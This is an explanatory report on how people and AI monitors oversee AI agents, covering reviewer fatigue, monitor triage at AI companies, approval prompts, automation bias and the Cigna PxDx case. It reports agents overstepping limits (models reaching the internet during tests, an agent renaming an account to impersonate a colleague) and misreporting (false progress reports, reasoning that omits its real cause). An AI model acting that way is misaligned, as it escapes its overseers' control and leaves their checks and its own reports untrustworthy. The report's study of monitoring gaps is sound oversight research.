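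| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that escalates too few cases lets dangerous actions through without human review. If it escalates too many, the reviewer spends their most attentive hours on harmless cases and is approving nearly everything by the time dangerous ones come up.

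Turan assumed the formula for fatigue rather than fitting it to real reviewers, and says that the result follows directly from the assumption. If reliability falls steeply enough as the number of cases grows, there must be a point beyond which more cases do harm. Experiments on approval would have to test whether real reviewers' reliability falls this way. Turan also unrealistically assumes that reviewers make no mistakes on their first case and never recover after a break.

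The range of 64% to 72% isn't a good general target, because it probably reflects Turan's unusual mix of cases as much as anything about reviewers. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, as ones that needed a person or should be blocked, so a perfect guard would have escalated 66% of them. In the refund office, where the agent gets about 1% of its settled cases wrong, escalating two-thirds of requests would be excessive.

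The labels can also be disputed. Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but if they disagree about what counts as a false alarm, they won't agree on the best threshold either.

The model is useful because it recognizes that reviewing one case uses attention and leaves less for other cases. A manager who adds a harmless category of case to the queue "to be on the safe side" may make the other categories less safe. Weighing only the harm from misses and false alarms leaves this effect out, because it treats each case separately.

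### The cheapest way to reach a target

An organisation can also start from the error rate it has to reach and work out the least reviewing that would achieve it. American states face this problem with SNAP, the federal programme that helps poor households buy food. Under a 2025 law, a state whose payment errors amount to 6% or more of its benefits will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of all the benefits it issues from October 2027. This could cost some states more than a billion dollars a year. One remedy is to have experienced staff check applications before the money goes out, but no state has enough staff to check them all.

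In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) used official audit records to simulate different ways of choosing what to check. A statistical risk score ranks households by how likely their payment is to be wrong, but the reviewer still has to search the file for the error. An AI system could instead flag a particular discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. Under the main assumptions, review based on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined scores with flags.

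Much of this advantage comes from the assumed speed and accuracy of the flags. In the simulation, a flag takes five minutes to review, 80% of flags point to real errors, and staff correct 80% of the real ones. An hour of work on flags therefore corrects

12 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 7.7

errors. Without a flag, checking one part of a file, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has an even chance of putting right whatever is wrong there. If one in three of the parts checked contained an error (a figure chosen here for illustration), an hour would correct

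6 × 1/3 × 0.5 = 1

error. The advantage persisted when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions widely, but nobody has yet shown that a real system can flag SNAP errors this accurately. The simulated system also can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would reveal it. An agency that reviewed only flags would never find these errors.

Reviewers can also work faster if they have less to check. Chohlas-Wood notes that experienced caseworkers in one state needed under five minutes a case to check income alone and about seven and a half to check more of the file. In the queue formula, that means a reviewer clears 12 cases an hour instead of eight. Checking only income may help more than adding another reviewer, as long as the errors that matter are mostly about income.

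### Machines that sort the flags

If there are still too many exceptions, the deployer can have another program decide which of the agent's cases a person sees. AI companies use this machine triage heavily on their own agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate AI model, called a monitor, reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags suspicious activity for people to examine. This review happens after the agent has acted.

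*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, draws on figures published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. After automated filtering and AI summaries, people review about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so a person reads roughly one in every one to two million transcripts overall. For OpenAI, the report infers from the company's disclosures that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' runs went to a person for review.

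The main argument for sorting in stages is that it makes false alarms less harmful. Anthropic's filters against harmful chats use a lightweight program to screen every exchange and a slower, more accurate one to check whatever the first one flags. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't cause the system to refuse an innocent user, so the company can make that stage more sensitive.

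Even a good first stage produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude judge the safety of each conversation straight after replying and give it a priority score for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. Suppose that 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful and that the same rates apply. The method would flag 780 of them, along with

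0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

harmless ones. Someone reading the flags in random order would go through about 14 for each real problem, which is why the priority score matters. The yardstick in this study was another classifier, so any harm that both programs missed doesn't count against the 78%.

Triage also allows searches of more records than staff could read. Anthropic found that some of its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and affected outside parties. It then ran a first scan over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. At three minutes each, people would have needed 460,000 hours for the second step, or about 250 staff for a year. The scan found the four known incidents again. An earlier search had missed one of them because it did not cover the relevant transcripts, a gap that more reviewing capacity would not have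 fixed.

Scoring conversations one at a time can also miss activity that is harmful only in bulk, as Anthropic discussed in its work on AI-written summaries. In a click farm, for example, each request looks innocent. The forty broken kettles would be missed for the same reason. Summaries that cover many conversations are meant to show a person such patterns, but the person then depends on what the summary includes.

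People read only 50 flags in 100,000. If the other 99,950 were false alarms or trivial, the filter worked as intended, but little published evidence shows whether they were. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to verify its safety practices and monitor measures like these.

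A surge would be harder to handle. If one incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, clearing them at 50 a week would take nearly two years. Pistillo and colleagues concede that staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but they doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

A short queue does not guarantee that a problem ends quickly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The mean wait in the queue formula covers only the three minutes between the flag and the start of the review.

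Human capacity also limits how well people can check the triage. One way to check it is to read a random sample of the flags that the filter removed. If people read 300 and find nothing serious, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the removed flags were serious. But if the filter removes 100,000 flags a week, 1% could mean up to 1,000 serious cases missed each week. To be equally confident that the filter was removing fewer than ten serious cases a week, people would have to read about 30,000 flags and find nothing serious, which would take more than eleven years at 50 flags a week.

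## When approval counts as review

Turan's model assumes a reviewer who at first catches every dangerous action and makes mistakes only because of tiredness. In experiments, people have caught a much smaller share, even early in a session.

When organisations treat a person's approval as proof that a decision was checked, they assume that the person looked at the case, could tell a right decision from a wrong one, was free to refuse, and would have refused a bad one. Any of these assumptions can be false. A clerk who approves an agent's proposal to refund £300 for a cracked lamp may never have opened the photograph, or may have opened it without being able to tell courier damage from a hammer blow. Another clerk can tell the difference but has a daily target that leaves no time to write the letter a refusal requires. A clerk with training and plenty of time may still go along with the agent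 because its note is confidently worded.

In each case the retailer's system shows "approved" with a name and a time. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists very similar premises as wrong assumptions about oversight: that operators know what to do, can do it and have "fitting intentions".

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this can lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

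The company later measured how much attention people pay to permission prompts and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary permission prompt. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

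Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Anthropic put the same commands to an automated classifier, a separate AI program that judges each action before it happens, and the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

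| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If each command had to pass both the classifier and the tester, the two would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first misses, but the testers caught only 5% of the commands that got past the classifier.

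The testers' refusal rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline resembles the one Turan assumed, but it starts from a far lower rate. Tiredness may not explain all of it. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless Anthropic placed the commands at random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who click through quickly.

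The study has other limits. Anthropic published it to support an upcoming change to its own product, which would make the classifier the default for most subscribers. The testers weren't risking their own projects, and people guarding their own files might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The study also covered only coding, where a prompt can be a line of dense technical text, which is harder to check than a clerk's photograph of a lamp.

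A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so the 89% also has to be read alongside the rate of false alarms on ordinary commands, which the August results don't include. In the company's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. These cases were less clear-cut than the planted commands, and 52 is a small sample.

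Anthropic also found a difference in real work. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own approval method, so people with riskier tasks may have preferred manual approval.

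### Why a 97% approval rate proves nothing

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes a rate this high as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The experiment suggests that the company is right, but the approval rate alone could not have shown it. Suppose three clerks each review 1,000 proposed refunds, of which 30 are wrong:

| How the clerk works | Wrong refunds refused | Correct refunds refused | Approval rate |
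|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every case and judges perfectly | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | About 1 | About 29 | 97% |
| Refuses only blurred photographs, all from honest customers | 0 | 30 | 97% |

More generally, let *b* be the share of cases that are bad, *c* the share of bad cases the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of good cases the reviewer refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

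A manager can't work out the three quantities on the right from the approval rate alone. Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's earlier post reported a 93% approval rate, and a rise to 97% could mean that users had grown careless or that the agent had started proposing better commands.

A seeded error is a known wrong case that an organisation places among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. The share of seeded errors that reviewers refuse estimates *c*. The planted commands in Anthropic's study were seeded errors, and they gave an estimate of 13.6%, at least for those testers and commands.

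The invented refund office could do the same with little staff time. Suppose the agent attaches a proposed decision to each of its 500 daily exceptions, and a manager adds five seeded cases a day. After 20 working days the clerks have seen 100 seeded cases, which takes five hours in total at three minutes each. If they refused 75, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 65% and 83%. With 15 refusals out of 20 seeded cases, the range would be about 50% to 90%. So a month of seeding gives a usable figure for the whole office but only a rough one for each of its four clerks.

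Seeded cases have to look real. If they all have the same odd order number, clerks will learn to spot it. Clerks who know about the seeding may read more carefully, which is welcome, but then the measured rate applies only while they expect to be tested. The rate also covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. If a clerk approves a seeded decision, the manager has to stop it from taking effect.

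A harder problem is that people may disagree about which answer is wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses this using the example of hiring. A developer may test its system against one statistical measure of fairness, while European discrimination law relies more on context and judges' intuition. When the right outcome is unclear, it is also hard to establish that the software wrongly swayed the person overseeing it. An unfair shortlist is therefore harder to plant as a test case than a refund for a lamp the customer never bought.

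### Plans, prompts and interruptions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, and users usually have an opinion about that. A prompt to approve a single command arrives in the middle of the work, perhaps after dozens of others, and judging it may require working out what the agent has done since the last one.

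The 39% has the same weakness as the 97%, so the two figures don't establish that people review plans well and commands badly. People may reject a plan because it is wrong, because they have changed their minds or because they asked for the wrong thing. Anthropic seeded no bad plans, so there is no value of *c* for plans to compare with the 13.6%. The 39% does show that users feel free to say no, which makes it unlikely that they approve commands because they think they have to.

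Many users have stopped approving actions one at a time. By the summer of 2026, 62% had at some point turned off the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts already off.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), an earlier study of the same product, compared new users with experienced ones. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

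People moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. This may be a sensible use of attention, since it could prevent more harm than clicking "yes" to every action. The February figures don't show whether it does, because they don't separate interruptions that stopped a mistake from those that only added a request. Anthropic also cautioned that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing the setting to suit their preferences.

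### Following good and bad advice alike

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Hiring is a natural place to study it. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the Washington experiment. The researchers recruited 575 people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations, and 528 of them provided usable data. In each trial, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two white men and two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic had equally good résumés, and the fifth man was unqualified. Each participant completed one trial without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations,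 whose racial bias the researchers controlled.

Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the AI recommended only candidates of one race for a high-status job, participants favoured that race about 90% of the time. Participants matched milder bias almost exactly. When the AI's bias was set at levels measured in real language models, it favoured white candidates for high-status jobs in 74% of cases, and participants did so in 75%.

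Participants seem to have read the résumés. Someone who chose three of the five at random would include the unqualified man 60% of the time, but participants chose him in only 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15%. The researchers excluded those trials, so the main results show people following the AI even when they had read closely enough to avoid him.

The AI influenced even participants who called its recommendations poor. Their chance of favouring white candidates for a high-status job still fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

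It's debatable whether this is automation bias in the strict sense. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so nothing in any one file counted against the AI's suggestion. Choosing two white men and one Black man for interview is defensible, and so is the reverse. As with the forty broken kettles, the problem was the pattern across many decisions, so a more attentive reviewer would not have solved it. The employer would have had to count who was chosen for interview across several hundred shortlists.

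Gaudeul and her co-authors at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a rather different result with experienced professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

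One group decided without AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, and say they did not find automation bias.

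The discriminatory generic AI still changed the results. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. Italian applicants also did worse under the generic AI.

The two experiments differ in how readily people followed a machine, probably partly because of their tasks. The Washington participants were choosing among equals, so a recommendation could break the tie, while the European professionals had differences in income, education and interview scores to weigh. The results are closer on the point that matters for oversight. Reviewers improve a set of decisions by refusing bad proposals more often than good ones, so that *c* is higher than *f*. A person who overrides half of all proposals, good and bad alike, looks independent but may contribute no more than one who overrides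 none.

Even so, it would be unfair to expect the European participants to separate the recommendations affected by discrimination perfectly from the rest. The generic AI also used education, income and interviews, so many of its recommendations would have been the same without the discriminatory inputs. Participants who wanted to resist the discrimination had to guess which recommendations it had changed.

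The participants could override the AI whenever they liked, but in later interviews some said they had less freedom at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer and would put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether decisions made with it turned out to be right. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

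### Cigna's batch signatures

The American health insurer Cigna provides an older and starker example. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It listed the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim didn't match the list, the system marked it for refusal and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign.

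According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in this way during two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 100 hours

for all the doctors together. At three minutes a claim, the same work would have taken 15,000 hours. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who put the time for 50 refusals at about ten seconds.

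Every premise behind approval was weak in this case. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches and never opened the patients' files, so even an expert had nothing to judge. Cigna also sent each doctor a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, though that doesn't prove that anyone would have punished a doctor for reading the files. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, too many for anyone to have read the files.

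Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, defended it as a way to save money. A conventional refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as the tests themselves, and Cigna had been paying many such claims because they weren't worth checking.

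Muney's point about cost is fair, and the same reasoning justified paying the invented retailer's doubtful £10 claims. But under PxDx, Cigna refused claims that nobody had read instead of paying them, which moved the cost of any error from Cigna to the patient. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal. If that was right, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have stood without anyone opening a file.

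Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, was one of the patients who did appeal, after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his records but still upheld the refusal because they showed no earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find one. Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer decided that the test had been medically necessary.

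Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx, because those plaintiffs had not received the letter Cigna sends with a PxDx refusal. The surviving claims concern the use of PxDx itself. The plaintiffs say it broke a promise in their insurance plans that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In its formal reply, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

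On 24 August 2026, the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking for a little more time. By then, two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to let them represent other patients, and trial was set for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The 1.2-second figure is therefore still an allegation in court, though one based on Cigna's own documents.

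PxDx is a fixed list, which is very different from an AI agent. But an agent would make approval without review harder to notice, because it could attach a fluent medical explanation to every refusal, and the file would look as though somebody had thought about the case.

### The case for keeping approval

Approval that stops 13.6% of dangerous commands is still better than no check at all. People also seem to notice some gross errors. Most of the Washington participants, for example, passed over the unqualified man. But the AI never recommended him, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have overruled the AI if it had.

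Approvers may also have information that the software lacks. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had missed and found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. Someone who tells an agent to "cancel my job" knows which job they meant, while the classifier has to infer it. The company accepted that for people who carefully approve every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression", and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This argument is strongest when approvers are judging what they themselves want, and it doesn't apply to a clerk who approves a stranger's refund.

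Requiring approval may also deter careless use, because people who must put their name to an agent's actions may think harder about what they ask it to do. None of these experiments measured this, and frequent prompts can instead make people more careless. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted Anthropic's classifier because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks altogether.

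The danger of keeping a weak check is that managers may rely on it as if it were a strong one. Suppose the retailer's agent proposes ten wrong refunds of £300 a day, and the manager believes that clerks catch nine of them. The expected loss is £300 a day, which may seem low enough to let the agent handle larger claims. If the clerks in fact catch wrong refunds only as often as the testers caught dangerous commands, the retailer is losing

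10 × £300 × (1 − 0.136) = £2,592

a day, and every one of those refunds has a clerk's approval on it.

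## Supervising an agent one does not understand

A clerk can open every file, have plenty of time and be free to refuse, and still approve a wrong refund because they misunderstood what the agent did. To supervise an agent, a person has to understand the task, the agent's limits, what it did in this case, and what would happen if they stopped it.

In the refund office, understanding the task means knowing what courier damage looks like and the policy on it. Understanding the agent's limits might mean knowing that it has trouble with photographs taken in poor light. Understanding what it did in a particular case includes knowing which documents it opened and whether it has already written to the customer.

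People easily overlook that a stop button prevents an agent's next action but does not undo its earlier ones. In one simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Stopping the agent during the wait would have left the account renamed.

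That run is one of 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. They found that restoring the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A restored agent can also repeat a payment that has already gone out.

### Knowledge, observation, control and intervention

Passi and Singh set four conditions for effective oversight. Knowledge means having a realistic idea of what the system can do and how it fails. Observation means seeing and interpreting its intermediate steps as well as its output. Control means being able to direct it, for instance by limiting its tools or forbidding certain actions. Intervention means stepping in soon enough to fix a problem.

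Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. But the builders of the systems Passi and Singh observed put most of their effort into intervention and some into control. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

The fruit-fly laboratory where an agent got an acceptable answer by using one fly to represent the group also had a good way to check work without reading all of it. In another task, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over about two seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so anyone who knows how flies walk can see that something has already gone wrong if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn.

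Checking the plot doesn't catch every error, though. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting the numbering, every label can shift by one video frame. The program still runs without errors and the legs still alternate on the plot, but each label describes the wrong moment. The researcher knew to worry about this because he understood both the software and the flies.

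### Reading the agent's steps

Most agents produce a trace, a running account of their plans, actions and reasons, often with screenshots. A supervisor can in principle read it and find any mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

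In the initial study, participants ran three tasks at once with the agent's existing display. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, one of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

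The failed pizza order shows how a trace can mislead even someone who reads it. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained two.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a "specification" listing what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow without showing how well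 the agent carried out each step.

In the last study, the researchers built the specification into a new display that linked each requirement to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Old display | New display |
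|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Mean time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught no more wrong answers with the new display, but they worked faster and were more confident when they were mistaken. Each of the last two rows is based on about a dozen judgements, so neither difference is certain. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to the false confidence, because the display showed a tick even when the agent's trace wrongly stated that it had met a requirement.

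Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new display's benefit. Few people would do that at work, since it defeats the purpose of having an agent.

### Confident and wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on how people check an agent's work. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect, which made an automatic check fail with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that the check did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

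Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was barely higher when they had fixed the defect.

Most of them weren't careless, since they did more than run the required check in 65 of the 71 cases. But they tested something connected with the particular risks of the task in only 40 cases. The test exposed the defect in 35 of those 40, and they recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two more cases by other means.

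One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a participant needed some idea of how the code might be wrong.

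Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Teaching staff to use an agent may therefore do little to help them catch its mistakes if they don't know the underlying work.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the improvement. An obvious failure also seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, whoever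 supervises the refund agent would usually lose that alertness before the next error, because the agent settles about 99 requests correctly for every one it gets wrong.

The defects were planted in short exercises, and detection rates varied from 8% to 75% by task. So the 39% isn't a general rate for coding, let alone for refunds.

### Why an explanation may not give the cause

An agent's trace usually mixes a record of its actions with text that gives reasons for them. The model generates those reasons, so the supervisor has to check them too. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

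One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful is to slip a hint into a question. The reasoning is unfaithful if the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a 2026 paper on how people read such reasoning, cites several studies in which models frequently left out the hint. It also cites evidence that a model can keep generating reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. A long calculation is therefore probably better evidence of how a model reached its answer than two sentences justifying a refused refund.

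An explanation can also be true but omit the deciding factor. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that how often this happens varies sharply between model families. A deployer would have trouble choosing a model on this basis. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI, which report some, use different methods.

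The retailer could run its own version of the hint test. Suppose the agent refuses a claim for a cracked lamp and gives the blurred photograph as the reason. Staff could resubmit the claim to a test copy of the agent, first with a sharp photograph and then with the blurred photograph and a better-written email. If only the better email changes the decision, the photograph was not the real reason. They would have to run each version several times because the agent's answers vary. This is too slow for every refusal, but it could show whether a class of refusals depends on something it shouldn't.

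### Several agents at once

Some systems divide a task among several agents, which adds their messages to what a supervisor has to read. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five agents. One plans and coordinates, and the others write code, run it, read files and browse the web. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two American cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. A supervisor reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to get through them.

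The supervisor would also have to notice missing information. An agent may fail to pass on a fact that another needs, or fail to ask for one it needs itself, and each agent's own work can still look sensible. A supervisor who starts reading where the trouble appears will usually have to go back a long way to find the mistake. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the typical fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the typical gap before it showed was two-thirds of the run.

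Sometimes the software that runs a group of agents gives an answer that none of them produced. Wang and colleagues searched the text of 58 failed Magentic-One runs and found that in 26 of them, a content filter run by the model's provider had shut down the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer anyway. People who had previously labelled the failures mostly blamed one of the other agents. Reid and colleagues warn that, in the longer term, agents' messages to each other could drift into forms that people can't read.

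### Do supervisors lose their skills?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's point about plant operators' fading skills to people who supervise agents. They add that the agents could get worse too, because developers may train later models on people's approvals. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training would favour smooth summaries over ones that make problems easy to see.

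Testing the central claim requires a clear definition of skill loss. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) compares the decisions people make after losing an algorithm's help with the decisions they would have made if they had never had it. Nobody can observe the same person both ways, so a good study needs a comparison group, which most workplace evidence lacks.

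The best-known measurement comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their hospitals introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, the share of their colonoscopies without AI that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly.

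A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before the AI period and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after the AI was removed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their initial rate.

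The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. An agent's supervisor is closer to the Polish situation, because they have to step in while the agent is still doing most of the work.

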